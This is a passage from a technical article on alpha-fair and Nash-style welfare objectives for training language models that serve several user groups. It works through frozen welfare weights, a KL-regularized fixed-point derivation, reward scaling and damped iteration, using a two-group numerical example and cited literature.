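$$p=\frac{5k-3}{3k+6},\qquad U_A=\frac{1.3\,k}{k+2},\qquad U_B=\frac{1.3}{k+2}.$$

The largest ratio any policy reaches is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, at p = 1. The formula therefore applies when α exceeds log 2/log 4.5, or about 0.46. For smaller α, the alpha-fair policy is the utilitarian policy. At α = 1, k = 2 and p = 7/12, or about 0.583. The utilities are 0.65 and 0.325, so the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2.

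With those weights, the weighted reward is 0.9 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.3 for response 1 and 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 for response 2, so every mixture of the two also has a weighted reward of 1.3.

| Policy | U_A | U_B | Sum with weights 1 and 2 | Power mean at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1.3 | 0.387 |
| p = 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.325 | 1.3 | 0.460 |
| p = 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 1.3 | 0.424 |

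The optimal policy maximizes the frozen sum, as the theorem requires, but so does every other policy. The converse therefore fails, because a policy can maximize the sum weighted with the optimal policy's weights and still be far from optimal. Retraining with the weights frozen at 1 to 2 would not favor p = 0.583 over any other policy. With weights of 1 to 1.99, the best policy would be p = 1, and with 1 to 2.01 it would be p = 0.

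The same tie occurs for every α above 0.46, because the example's optimum is then a mixture of responses. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that a deterministic policy is always good enough when the objective is a fixed weighted sum. A randomized policy can therefore be optimal for fixed weights only if the responses it mixes have equal weighted reward, which requires B's weight at the optimum to be exactly twice A's. α = 1, 2 and 6 lead to p = 0.583, 0.397 and 0.279, but all three policies produce the same weights, so the developer's choice of α could not be determined from the final weights alone.

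The weights determine the policy when the optimum is a corner of the attainable set. Suppose the model can also give a third response, worth 0.7 to A and 0.4 to B. For any α between 0 and about 2.48, always giving that response is optimal. At α = 1 its weights stand 1 to 1.75, with which it scores 1.4, against 1.25 for response 1 and 1.175 for response 2. (A KL penalty removes ties of this sort and restores the converse even where the optimum is a mixture.)

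### What carries over to neural networks

The gradient identity requires only differentiability, so it holds for any neural network. The gradient of the weighted sum with frozen weights is therefore zero at any parameters where the welfare gradient is zero, but this is only a local result. Ganesh and Aggarwal point out that a concave welfare function does not make the problem concave in the network's parameters, because each expected reward is generally a non-concave function of them. *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) recounts that research on policy gradients long concentrated on guarantees of reaching a stationary point, even with a single reward.

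The attainable utilities may not form a convex set either, and then the theorem can fail. Suppose the model in the example can only be deterministic, so that p is 0 or 1. At α = 2 the better choice is p = 0, which gives A a utility of 0.3 and B a utility of 0.5. A's weight is then 2.78 times B's. With those weights response 1 scores 2.70 and response 2 scores only 1.33, so the optimal policy does not maximize its own weighted sum. The other policy fails in the same way. At p = 1, B's weight is 20.25 times A's, and response 2 scores 10.4 while response 1 scores 4.95. Since neither policy is a fixed point, a developer who alternated between updating the weights and retraining would switch responses forever. Large language models can represent mixtures of responses, so their attainable set is probably much closer to convex, but that doesn't ensure that training finds the best point in it.

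The reverse half of the theorem needs weaker assumptions, since its proof uses only the concavity of the alpha-fair objective in the utilities. If a network's policy maximizes the sum of utilities weighted by its own group weights, over all policies the network can represent, it is alpha-fair optimal among them, whatever the shape of the attainable set. This condition is hard to verify because a zero gradient doesn't show that the policy is a global maximum.

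Estimates made with frozen weights can also be wrong over long steps. At p = 0.5 and α = 2, the frozen-weight estimate is that moving to p = 0 raises the additive form by 0.20, but it falls by 0.40 because A's weight rises as A's utility drops. To account for this, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the new and old policies from the frozen-weight estimate. The result is a lower bound on the true gain, so maximizing it never reduces welfare. The method is guaranteed to converge only to a Nash equilibrium, where no single agent can raise welfare by changing its own policy, though several agents changing together might.

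### Weights based on progress instead of utility

Another use of the alpha-fair formula also produces a weighted sum of gradients, but the weights have a different meaning. FairGrad, the method of Ban and Ji, chooses an update direction d for a model that performs several tasks. If g_i is the gradient of task i's loss, a small step along −d reduces that loss at the rate g_i·d. FairGrad maximizes

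$$\sum_i\frac{(g_i\cdot d)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

over directions of limited length, subject to no task getting worse. The solution is d = Σ w_i g_i with w_i = (g_i·d)^−α. The task that would improve least in the current step gets the largest weight, however well or badly the model already performs it.

The two rules can favor opposite groups. Suppose group A has a utility of 0.9 and a gradient of length 0.1, group B has a utility of 0.2 and a gradient of length 1, and the gradients are at right angles. At α = 1, FairGrad's weights are the reciprocals of the gradient lengths, so A gets ten times B's weight, whereas utility-based weights would give B 4.5 times A's weight.

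In the two-group example, every change in p helps one group and hurts the other, so FairGrad's constraint rules out any movement. It would stay wherever it began, including at p = 1. FairGrad is guaranteed to converge to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every task at once, and every p in the example qualifies. This suits the problem it was built for, in which tasks with large gradients dominate the others. On a benchmark of 11 molecular properties, FairGrad's average performance loss relative to separately trained models was 57.9%, compared with 177.6% for minimizing the average loss. This result supports balancing progress between tasks, but not any particular distribution of utility between groups. Ban and Ji also try alpha-fair transformations of the losses themselves, which makes the weights depend on loss levels again.

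### Is it just utilitarianism?

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy helps one group without hurting another. Over a convex set, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. In the example, every p is Pareto-optimal, including the max-min policy. If maximizing some weighted sum were enough to make a policy utilitarian, max-min would be utilitarian too, and the term would exclude almost nothing. Calling a policy utilitarian is informative only if something other than the solution fixes the weights.

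The best-known argument for utilitarianism uses fixed weights. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain premises, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) summarizes the premises: each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. One set of weights then ranks every lottery, regardless of which ones are available. Alpha-fair weights change with the options. When the third response above becomes available, B's relative weight at α = 1 falls from 2 to 1.75, although nobody's preferences have changed. This isn't inconsistent, because the alpha-fair ranking of utilities stays the same, but it means that alpha-fairness doesn't use Harsanyi's fixed weighted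 sum.

Researchers on language-model training cite Harsanyi's theorem as the reason for maximizing average utility, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) do in *The Sign Estimator*. They also show that standard reward modelling does not recover that average. With Gaussian data and linear utilities, fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons gives a reweighted average in which people with strong preferences count for less. If 70% of people slightly prefer one response and 30% strongly prefer the other, the fitted model can score the majority's response higher no matter how strong the minority's preference is. Training on such a model can therefore maximize a weighted sum with weights that nobody chose and few utilitarians would defend.

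Alpha-fairness violates one premise, the independence axiom for society, which requires that if society prefers one lottery to another, it still does after each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery. Peter Diamond objected to the axiom in 1967 with an example that Epstein and Segal describe. A government must give one indivisible good to one of two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin. If society is indifferent between A and B having the good, independence makes it indifferent between either outcome and the coin toss. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance. A utilitarian sum cannot reflect this difference because, as *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) notes, linearity of expectation gives it the same value whether one evaluates it before or after the draw.

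When applied to expected utilities, alpha-fair objectives with α above zero rank the toss higher, as they did the coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The welfare weights at the toss are equal, and with equal weights every way of allocating the good gets the same score. The converse therefore fails in Diamond's case too, because the unfair lotteries maximize the equal-weight sum as well as the fair one does.

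Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people acting for society should meet "higher standards of rationality" than in private life. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) quotes this along with Amartya Sen's answer that a higher standard need not include independence. It adds that Harsanyi's axiom prevents society from being more cautious about risk than its members are, which is hard to describe as a higher standard.

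A more practical difficulty is that anyone who favours tossing the coin seems to have the same reason to toss it again after A wins, and so on endlessly. Epstein and Segal answer that the fairness of a procedure depends on the chances people had, so once both have had an equal chance, giving the good to the winner is fair. Their example has two people, one unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, while no money is worth 0, one unit is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. If welfare is the product of expected utilities, the best plan is to toss for health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser has 2. Maximizing the product again at that point would give the loser all the money, since 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2.

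The inconsistency arises because the welfare weights change once the outcome is known. Weights based on the expected utilities of 7 are equal, so the original plan beats the revision by 14 to 13. Weights based on the realized utilities of 12 and 2 favour the loser six to one, which makes the revision better. An alpha-fair policy trained on expected rewards uses the first kind of weight, so there is no reason to depart from the policy's randomization after a response is drawn.

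Harsanyi also argued that a lottery adds nothing, because accidents of birth have already randomized people's circumstances. Epstein and Segal agree that nature's lottery can be as fair as an artificial one, so in their model society randomizes only between options it ranks equally. They replace independence with a symmetry condition and a preference for randomizing in such cases, and derive a quadratic welfare function. For two equally weighted groups, one such function is the product of utilities, which is the alpha-fair objective at α = 1.

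A utilitarian can also respond by counting a fair chance as part of what each person values. Losing a toss is then better than being passed over, so an ordinary sum of utilities ranks the toss higher. This is coherent, but a reward model that scores only the response cannot implement it, because the same response could come from a fair draw or from favouritism. On balance, Diamond's objection does not refute utilitarianism, but it shows that alpha-fairness is a rival to Harsanyi's version rather than a restatement of it. When a policy answers the same people many times, chance largely averages out, and the remaining dispute is whether unequal averages matter in themselves.

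Utilitarian optimization can be fair without weights when the parties are interchangeable. Tu and colleagues prove that if the participants in a system are identical, a policy that maximizes their average reward among policies that ignore identity is also optimal for a broad class of concave fairness measures. Such policies give everyone the same expected reward, which leaves no inequality to penalize. In Diamond's case, the policy that ignores identity is the coin toss. Groups A and B in the running example want different things, so the result doesn't apply to them, and fairness between them has to come from the weights.

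The idea of letting the solution determine the weights predates alpha-fairness, and its original purpose was not egalitarian. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, used it to prove that a competitive market has an equilibrium. Maximizing any weighted sum of consumers' utilities yields an allocation and a set of prices at which some consumers would spend more than their income and others less. Negishi's construction lowers the weights of the overspenders, raises those of the underspenders, and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of weights balances every budget. The resulting allocation is a market equilibrium, and each consumer's weight is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, the utility they would gain per small unit of extra income. The proof assumes concave utilities and convex production possibilities.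 *Yquilibrium* (2023) gives an example of a non-convex economy in which maximizing a weighted sum does not identify the Pareto-optimal allocations, much like the deterministic model above.

Negishi's weights favour the rich, because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains that climate models with several regions commonly use such weights, and without them the optimal policy would move consumption from rich regions to poor ones. Suppose utility is the logarithm of consumption, and one region consumes ten times as much per person as another. An extra unit of consumption then adds ten times as much to an unweighted sum if it goes to the poorer region. Negishi's weights of 10 to 1 in favour of the richer region cancel that difference, so a transfer brings no gain in the weighted sum.

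## The KL-regularized optimal policy as a fixed point

In the two-group example without a KL penalty, every policy has the same weighted reward at the optimal weights, so we can't find the optimal policy from the weights alone. Adding a KL penalty with any β above zero breaks this tie. The optimal policy then has the same exponential form as in ordinary training, with the weighted reward in place of the single reward, but the weights inside the exponential depend on the policy.

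### Derivation

Let F be the welfare function in either form. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=F\big(U(\pi)\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

Let ρ(x) be the probability of prompt x, and let R_w(x, y) = Σ w_g r_g(x, y) be the weighted reward. Suppose we slightly increase the probability of response y on prompt x.

1. Group g's utility rises at the rate ρ(x) r_g(x, y), so by the chain rule welfare rises at the rate ρ(x) R_w(x, y).
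2. The KL divergence rises at the rate ρ(x)[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1].
3. The probabilities for each prompt must sum to one, so extra probability for one response has to come from another. At the optimum no such transfer helps, which means that the net rate is the same for every response to a given prompt. After dividing by ρ(x), this gives

$$R_{w}(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}-\beta=\lambda(x),$$

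where λ(x) does not depend on y.

4. Solving for π* gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g w^*_g\,r_g(x,y)\Big),\qquad w^*_g=\frac{\partial F}{\partial U_g}\Big|_{U(\pi^*)}.$$

In the additive form, w*_g = ω_g U_g(π*)^−α. Step 3 assumes that no response has probability zero. The logarithm guarantees this because it tends to minus infinity as a response's probability approaches zero, so raising that probability slightly above zero always improves the objective. *EXACT* (2026), a method for personalizing a language model while it generates text, uses the same Lagrange-multiplier argument for one fixed reward. The only difference here is that the reward comes from the chain rule.

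### Why this is an equation and not a closed form

With a fixed reward, the right-hand side contains only known quantities, but here it also contains the weights, which depend on π* through the utilities. The formula therefore gives a condition that the optimal policy must satisfy, and a developer still has to find a policy that satisfies it.

Take the two-group example with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1, α = 1 and the additive form. The weights are 0.5/U_A and 0.5/U_B. Response 1 is worth 0.6 more than response 2 to A and 0.3 less to B, so the formula becomes

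$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{0.1}\Big(\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.6p}-\frac{0.15}{0.5-0.3p}\Big).$$

The left side rises with p and the right side falls, so they cross exactly once, at p ≈ 0.557. We can't solve for p algebraically, but we can easily check this value. At p = 0.557, the utilities are 0.634 and 0.333, and the weights are 0.789 and 1.501. The weighted rewards are then 1.010 for response 1 and 0.987 for response 2. Dividing the difference, 0.0228, by β gives 0.228. The exponential of 0.228 is 1.256, which is the odds of choosing response 1 and corresponds to a probability of 0.557. The penalty has moved the policy's probability from 0.583 to 0.557, about a third of the way back to the reference policy's 0.5.

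Computing the weights at the reference policy gives a closed-form approximation, which is reliable only when β is large enough to keep the step short. Siddique and colleagues do something similar to make a trained agent fairer without retraining. They replace the welfare function with a local approximation around the base policy and solve that exactly. In the example, the reference policy's weights are 0.833 and 1.429, and the closed form with those weights gives p = 0.671. This is a bad answer because the product of the two utilities, which α = 1 maximizes when the groups have equal weight, is 0.2099, slightly below the reference policy's 0.21.

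Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, derive equations of this kind from a different training objective. They train a model whose users see only the best of several sampled responses, and maximize how often that response beats one from the base model. The optimal policy is again the reference policy times an exponential, and the reward in the exponent is the derivative of the win rate at the optimal policy. They call the equations for the policy and the reward coupled, and warn that it is unclear whether alternating between them leads to the optimum.

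*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) compares the ordinary closed form with a policy defined only as a fixed point, in which a response's reward is the probability that people prefer it to a response from the same policy. That fixed point is an equilibrium of a game, whereas the alpha-fair fixed point maximizes a single concave objective and is therefore much easier to reason about.

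### One weight per group

A language model's policy has a probability for every possible response to every prompt. Yet once the weights are known, the formula gives all of these probabilities, and the weights are the same for every prompt because each utility is an average over prompts. Write π_w for the policy that the formula gives for a list of weights w. The whole problem is then to solve

$$w_g=\omega_g\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_w}[r_g(x,y)]\Big)^{-\alpha}\qquad\text{for each group } g.$$

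Two groups give two unknown weights, however many prompts the model trains on. If the welfare function applied to each prompt's averages separately, a million prompts would require two million weights, although each prompt's pair could be solved for on its own.

The reduction can also be derived without the derivative calculation. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) considers the family of distributions made by multiplying a base distribution by the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed quantities. Each member has a smaller KL divergence from the base than any other distribution with the same averages of those quantities. Here the quantities are the group rewards and their coefficients are w_g/β. The result is for a single distribution, but it extends to many prompts because training doesn't change how often each prompt appears. The best policy must have the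 lowest divergence of any policy with the same group utilities, so it belongs to this family, and the welfare function determines only which member it is.

Two simpler problems have a single unknown for the same reason. Wachi and colleagues maximize one reward subject to a minimum average safety score. Their optimal policy tilts the reference policy by the reward plus λ times the safety score, with the same λ for all prompts. *Differential Beliefs in Financial Markets Under Information Constraints* (2025) minimizes the squared distance between a distribution's average and a target, plus a multiple of the KL divergence from a prior. This problem reduces to one fixed-point equation in one number. The required safety score determines λ in the first problem, whereas the alpha-fair problem has no such threshold, and each weight must be consistent with the utility it produces.

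Wachi and colleagues also use the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. A developer who knew the final weights could therefore train on one group's reward and then the other's, in either order, using β divided by the group's weight as the coefficient at each step. In the example, training on A's reward multiplies the odds of response 1 by about 114, and the intermediate policy gives that response 99.1% of the time. Training on B's reward then multiplies the odds by 0.0111, bringing them back to 1.256. An exact optimizer would reach the same final policy this way, but the method would work poorly for a real network because the second stage would rarely sample the response whose probability it needs to restore.

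Sharing weights across prompts also makes the optimal policy on each prompt depend on unrelated prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are replaced with ones where A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.3 whatever the model chooses. The rewards on the remaining prompts stay the same, but the optimal p there falls from 0.557 to 0.42. The new prompts raise A's average and lower B's slightly, so B's weight rises relative to A's on every prompt. A developer who changes the mix of training prompts therefore also changes how the model resolves conflicts on the prompts that stayed the same.

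### Existence, uniqueness and frozen weights

Suppose that there are finitely many prompts and responses, as there are when response length is limited, and that every policy gives every group a positive utility. Then the objective J is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so some policy maximizes it. The derivation shows that any maximizing policy satisfies the fixed-point equation, so the equation has at least one solution.

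J has at most one maximizer. Each utility is linear in the response probabilities and F is concave, so welfare is concave in the policy. The KL divergence is strictly convex, so J is strictly concave. If two different policies both maximized J, the policy halfway between them would score higher than either, which is impossible.

A slightly longer argument gives more. For any policy π, let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for π's own weights when they are held fixed. As in the proof without a penalty, concavity keeps the welfare of any other policy π′ at or below the tangent at π. The tangent is an ordinary weighted reward, and for an ordinary reward the penalized objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence from its optimal policy. Substituting this for both π and π′ gives

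$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

If π is a fixed point, then π = π̂ and the right-hand side is −β KL(π′‖π), so every other policy π′ scores lower than π by at least β KL(π′‖π). The optimal policy is therefore the only fixed point.

The inequality also bounds how far any policy is from optimal. Setting π′ = π* and dropping the last term shows that π falls short of the best possible score by at most β KL(π‖π̂), a bound that can be computed without knowing π*. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, 2022) proves this bound and the matching lower bound, β KL(π‖π*), for a different problem, where the distribution is over the parameters of neurons in a very wide network. The penalty there is an entropy term, which differs from the KL divergence only by a linear term. The paper credits the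 fixed-point equation to Hu et al. (2019). In the example, the reference policy's own weights give p̂ = 0.671, so its shortfall is at most 0.0062. The true shortfall is 0.0020, and the lower bound is 0.0006.

The argument covers all probability distributions over responses, so for a neural network the guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which training may not reach.

With KL regularization, freezing the weights at w* recovers the optimal policy π*. The problem becomes ordinary training on a fixed reward, which has exactly one solution, and by the formula that solution is π*. For example, with β = 0.1 and weights frozen at 0.789 and 1.501, only p = 0.557 is optimal.

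How precisely a developer must know the weights depends on β. The table uses α = 1 and the additive form throughout.

| β | Optimal p | B's weight relative to A's | p from frozen weights if B's is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.515 | 1.76 | 0.514 |
| 0.1 | 0.557 | 1.90 | 0.546 |
| 0.01 | 0.580 | 1.99 | 0.465 |
| 0 | 0.583 | 2 | 0 |

At β = 0.01, a 1% error in one weight moves the policy to the other side of the reference policy. The converse that failed without a penalty is therefore true for every positive β, but it is of little practical use when β is small, because any real estimate of the weights has some error. Freezing the weights of the unpenalized optimum, which are exactly 1 to 2, shows the same sensitivity. At any β they give the reference policy, p = 0.5, because they make the two responses equally valuable. This sensitivity also affects how a developer should compute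 the fixed point.

### The penalty outside or inside the welfare function

So far the penalty has stood outside the welfare function, subtracted once from the total. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) writes its max-min objective this way, as the smallest group utility minus β times the divergence. Xiong and Singh instead subtract the penalty from each group's expected reward before combining the groups, so that the utilities entering the welfare function are

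$$V_g(\pi)=U_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}).$$

The choice makes no difference for the utilitarian and max-min objectives, because subtracting the same amount from every group's utility lowers both the weighted average and the minimum by that amount. It does make a difference for values of α between these two cases.

With the penalty inside, each group's weight multiplies the penalty as well as the reward. Repeating the derivation gives

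$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\frac{\sum_g w_g\,r_g(x,y)}{\sum_g w_g}\Big),\qquad w_g=\omega_g V_g^{-\alpha}.$$

Only the normalized weights matter, so the exponent contains a weighted average of the group rewards. This average has the same units as the original rewards, so β has the same meaning as in ordinary training. The solution is again unique where every V_g is positive.

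With the penalty outside, the exponent contains the weighted sum instead of the average. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying a reward and β by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Dividing both by the sum of the weights therefore turns the sum into an average and the coefficient into

$$\beta_{\rm eff}=\frac{\beta}{\sum_g w_g}.$$

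In the example, the additive weights sum to 2.29, so a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.044. With the penalty inside, the same β gives p = 0.540 instead of 0.557. The power mean gives a result close to the inside version even when the penalty is outside. Its weights sum to 1 when all groups have the same utility and to at least 1 otherwise. Here they sum to 1.05, and p is 0.541.

With the penalty inside the utility, V_g equals −β KL(π‖π_g) up to a constant, where π_g is the policy that ordinary KL-regularized training would produce for group g alone. A group's penalized utility therefore falls as the shared policy moves away from π_g. Xiong and Singh show that each V_g can be computed from the probabilities of such policies, without a separate reward model. The optimal shared policy is the weighted geometric mean of the group policies, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. In the example,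 A's own policy gives response 1 with probability 0.998 and B's with 0.047, and weights of 0.351 and 0.649 combine them into 0.540. Statisticians call this rule logarithmic pooling. Vojnović's agents use it to average their neighbours' policies, with weights that depend on who observes whom. One of the methods in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) instead keeps a separate policy for each cluster of users, which avoids weighing the clusters against each other but requires maintaining several models.

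The inside version has two drawbacks. Utilities must stay positive after the penalty, and at β = 0.1 a divergence of 10 would subtract 1 from every group's utility, which is more than any policy in the example can achieve. The penalty also acts as a negative shift, which makes the objective more averse to inequality as the policy moves away from the reference. At p = 1, the divergence is log 2, so the penalty is 0.069. With α = 1, this raises B's weight from 4.5 to 6.4 times A's. A positive shift ν has the opposite effect and, unlike the penalty, stays constant during training.

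On balance, the power mean with the penalty outside it looks like the safer default. It keeps β close to its usual meaning, makes the ratio of the weights depend only on the utilities, and requires only the original utilities to be positive.

### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies each additive weight by c^−α, because the utilities have also grown by c. The weighted reward therefore changes by a factor of

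$$c\cdot c^{-\alpha}=c^{\,1-\alpha}.$$

At α = 0, this is the ordinary factor of c. At α = 1 the two effects cancel and the policy does not change. Above α = 1, larger rewards make the weighted reward smaller. With c = 100 and α = 3 it shrinks ten-thousandfold, which has the same effect on the policy as raising β from 0.1 to 1,000. In the example, p at α = 3 and β = 0.1 is 0.342, reasonably close to the unpenalized optimum of 0.337. If a developer rescores the same responses from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, p becomes 0.4995. Training would appear to do nothing, although neither the preferences nor α and β have changed. (Weights this small can also underflow in a computer's arithmetic.)

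The power mean's weights depend only on ratios of utilities, so multiplying all rewards by c multiplies its weighted reward by c, as it would a single reward. The same is true of either form with the penalty inside. The plain product of the utilities is a worse choice. It ranks policies as the Nash objective does when population weights are equal. Mandal and Gan differentiate it in a problem without a KL penalty, and find that each group's weight is the product divided by that group's utility. With n groups, multiplying rewards by c multiplies the weighted reward by cⁿ, so with ten groups, multiplying rewards by 100 multiplies it by 10²⁰.

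At α = 1, welfare in the additive form is an average of logarithms, so the optimal policy does not depend on the units of utility and β can be interpreted in terms of proportional losses. At β = 0.1, one unit of KL divergence lowers the objective as much as a loss of about 10% of every group's utility.

Another way to avoid the problem is to cap the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that in ordinary training, a solution under a cap also solves the penalized problem for some coefficient, and the usual duality argument extends this to a concave welfare function. Under a cap, the two alpha-fair forms have the same solution because they rank policies in the same order. Without a shift, the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the solution either. In the example, both forms select the policy p = 0.557 when the cap equals its divergence, 0.0064. Selecting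 the same policy with a penalty requires β = 0.1 for the additive form and β = 0.046 for the power mean.

### When the ordinary closed form applies

If the welfare function applies to the rewards of each response, as in GTAlign, the score F(r(x, y)) is an ordinary reward and no fixed point arises. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{F(r(x,y))}{\beta}\Big).$$

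With α = 1 and the additive form, response 1 scores ½ log 0.9 + ½ log 0.2 = −0.857 and response 2 scores −0.949. At β = 0.1 this gives p = 0.713, compared with 0.557 when the welfare function applies to the expected rewards. As β falls to zero, the response-level policy goes to p = 1, because mixing in the lower-scoring response only lowers the expected score. The policy based on expected rewards goes to p = 0.583.

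The table compares the versions at α = 1 and β = 0.1, before and after multiplying all rewards by 100.

| Objective | p | p with rewards × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive form of expected rewards, penalty outside | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Power mean of expected rewards, penalty outside | 0.541 | 0.582 |
| Either form of expected rewards, penalty inside | 0.540 | 0.582 |
| Additive form of each response's rewards | 0.713 | 0.713 |

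Some published methods belong in the last row even though their objectives contain the same logarithm. *TriAlign* (2026), which trains personalized language models to stay consistent about facts, adds λ log(R + ε) to each agent's return R inside the expectation, where ε keeps the logarithm defined. It then uses estimates of each action's return to improve the policy under a KL limit. When those estimates are held fixed, this is an ordinary problem with a transformed reward, so the exponential formula applies.

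*APPA* holds its group weights fixed within each iteration and changes them between iterations. Within an iteration, it combines the groups' rewards for each response into one fixed number, so adding a KL penalty would give an optimal policy with the usual closed form. The weights still depend on the policy, but on the one from the previous iteration.

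## Computing the fixed point

To find the optimal policy, a developer needs weights that match those implied by the utilities of the policy they produce. The problem has only one unknown per group, but testing one set of weights can involve training a language model, so the available procedures differ mainly in how much training they require. The numbers below come from the two-group example with a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1, α = 1 and the additive form, where the solution is p ≈ 0.557.

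### Plain iteration and averaging

The simplest procedure alternates between the two halves of the fixed-point equation.

1. Estimate each group's utility under the current policy and compute the weights w_g = ω_g U_g^−α.
2. Freeze the weights and solve the utilitarian problem, which means training on the weighted reward with the usual KL penalty.
3. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

Each round requires a full training run, and the procedure fails in the example. The table compares it with two averaged versions. All three start from the reference policy.

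| Round | Plain iteration | Averaging log-odds, η = 0.3 | Averaging probabilities, shrinking steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.671 | 0.553 | 0.671 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.556 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 0.916 | 0.557 | 0.609 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.557 | 0.557 |

Plain iteration ends up alternating forever between p = 0.016 and p = 0.999 because each retraining overcorrects. A policy that favours A raises A's utility and lowers B's, so the new weights favour B too strongly, and the next policy almost never gives response 1.

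How strongly it overcorrects depends on the slope of the map from old log-odds to new log-odds at the solution. Two effects multiply to give this slope. Raising group k's weight by a small amount dw_k adds r_k dw_k/β to the exponent of the policy, which changes group g's utility by

$$dU_g=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_g,r_k)\,dw_k,$$

where the covariance is across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The change in utility then changes g's weight by −α w_g dU_g/U_g. With one prompt and two responses, the combined slope is −s, where

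$$s=\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\sum_g \frac{w_g\,\sigma_g^2}{U_g}$$

and σ_g² is the variance of group g's reward under the policy. In the example, the variances are 0.0888 for A and 0.0222 for B, so s = 10 × (0.1105 + 0.1001), or about 2.1. An error in the log-odds therefore changes sign and more than doubles in each round. Plain iteration converges near the solution only if s is below 1.

With more responses or prompts, the map has one slope for each independent direction in which the weights can move. All of these slopes are zero or negative, and the formula for s gives an upper limit on the size of the steepest. s depends on α/β and on how much the rewards vary between responses. Doubling every reward gap between responses, with the utilities and the policy held fixed, quadruples s. In the example, s is 0.22 at β = 1, where plain iteration works well, and 21 at β = 0.01.

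The remedy is to move only part of the way. If T(ℓ) is the log-odds that retraining would produce from a policy with log-odds ℓ, the damped update is

$$\ell_{\rm new}=(1-\eta)\,\ell+\eta\,T(\ell).$$

Its slope at the solution is 1 − η(1 + s), which lies between −1 and 1 when

$$\eta<\frac{2}{1+s}.$$

In the example, the limit on η is 0.64. Setting η = 1/(1 + s), about 0.32, makes the slope zero, which is why η = 0.3 does so well in the table. Because log-odds are linear in the group weights, averaging those weights and retraining on the average has the same effect as merging two networks. The reference policy counts as having group weights of zero.

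The form of the objective affects the limit too. These values are for β = 0.1.

| α | s, additive form | Largest η | s, power mean | Largest η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 696 | 0.003 | 4.4 | 0.37 |

Most of the growth in the additive column comes from the units of reward. Raising utilities below 1 to the power −6 gives very large weights, which have the same effect as a much smaller β. With the power mean at α = 1, even plain iteration converges, but each round removes only about 3% of the error.

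The same oscillation occurs in mean-field games, in which each of very many players responds to the average behaviour of all of them. These games are relevant here because, by a result used in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024), maximizing any concave function of how often a policy visits each state and action is equivalent to such a game. *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022) notes that plain iteration converges only for a restricted class of games and typically oscillates outside it. An entropy penalty on the players' policies makes convergence easier, but according to *Machine Learning Methods for Large Population Games with Applications in Operations Research* (2024), it also changes the equilibrium. Raising β to stop the oscillation likewise changes the problem being solved.

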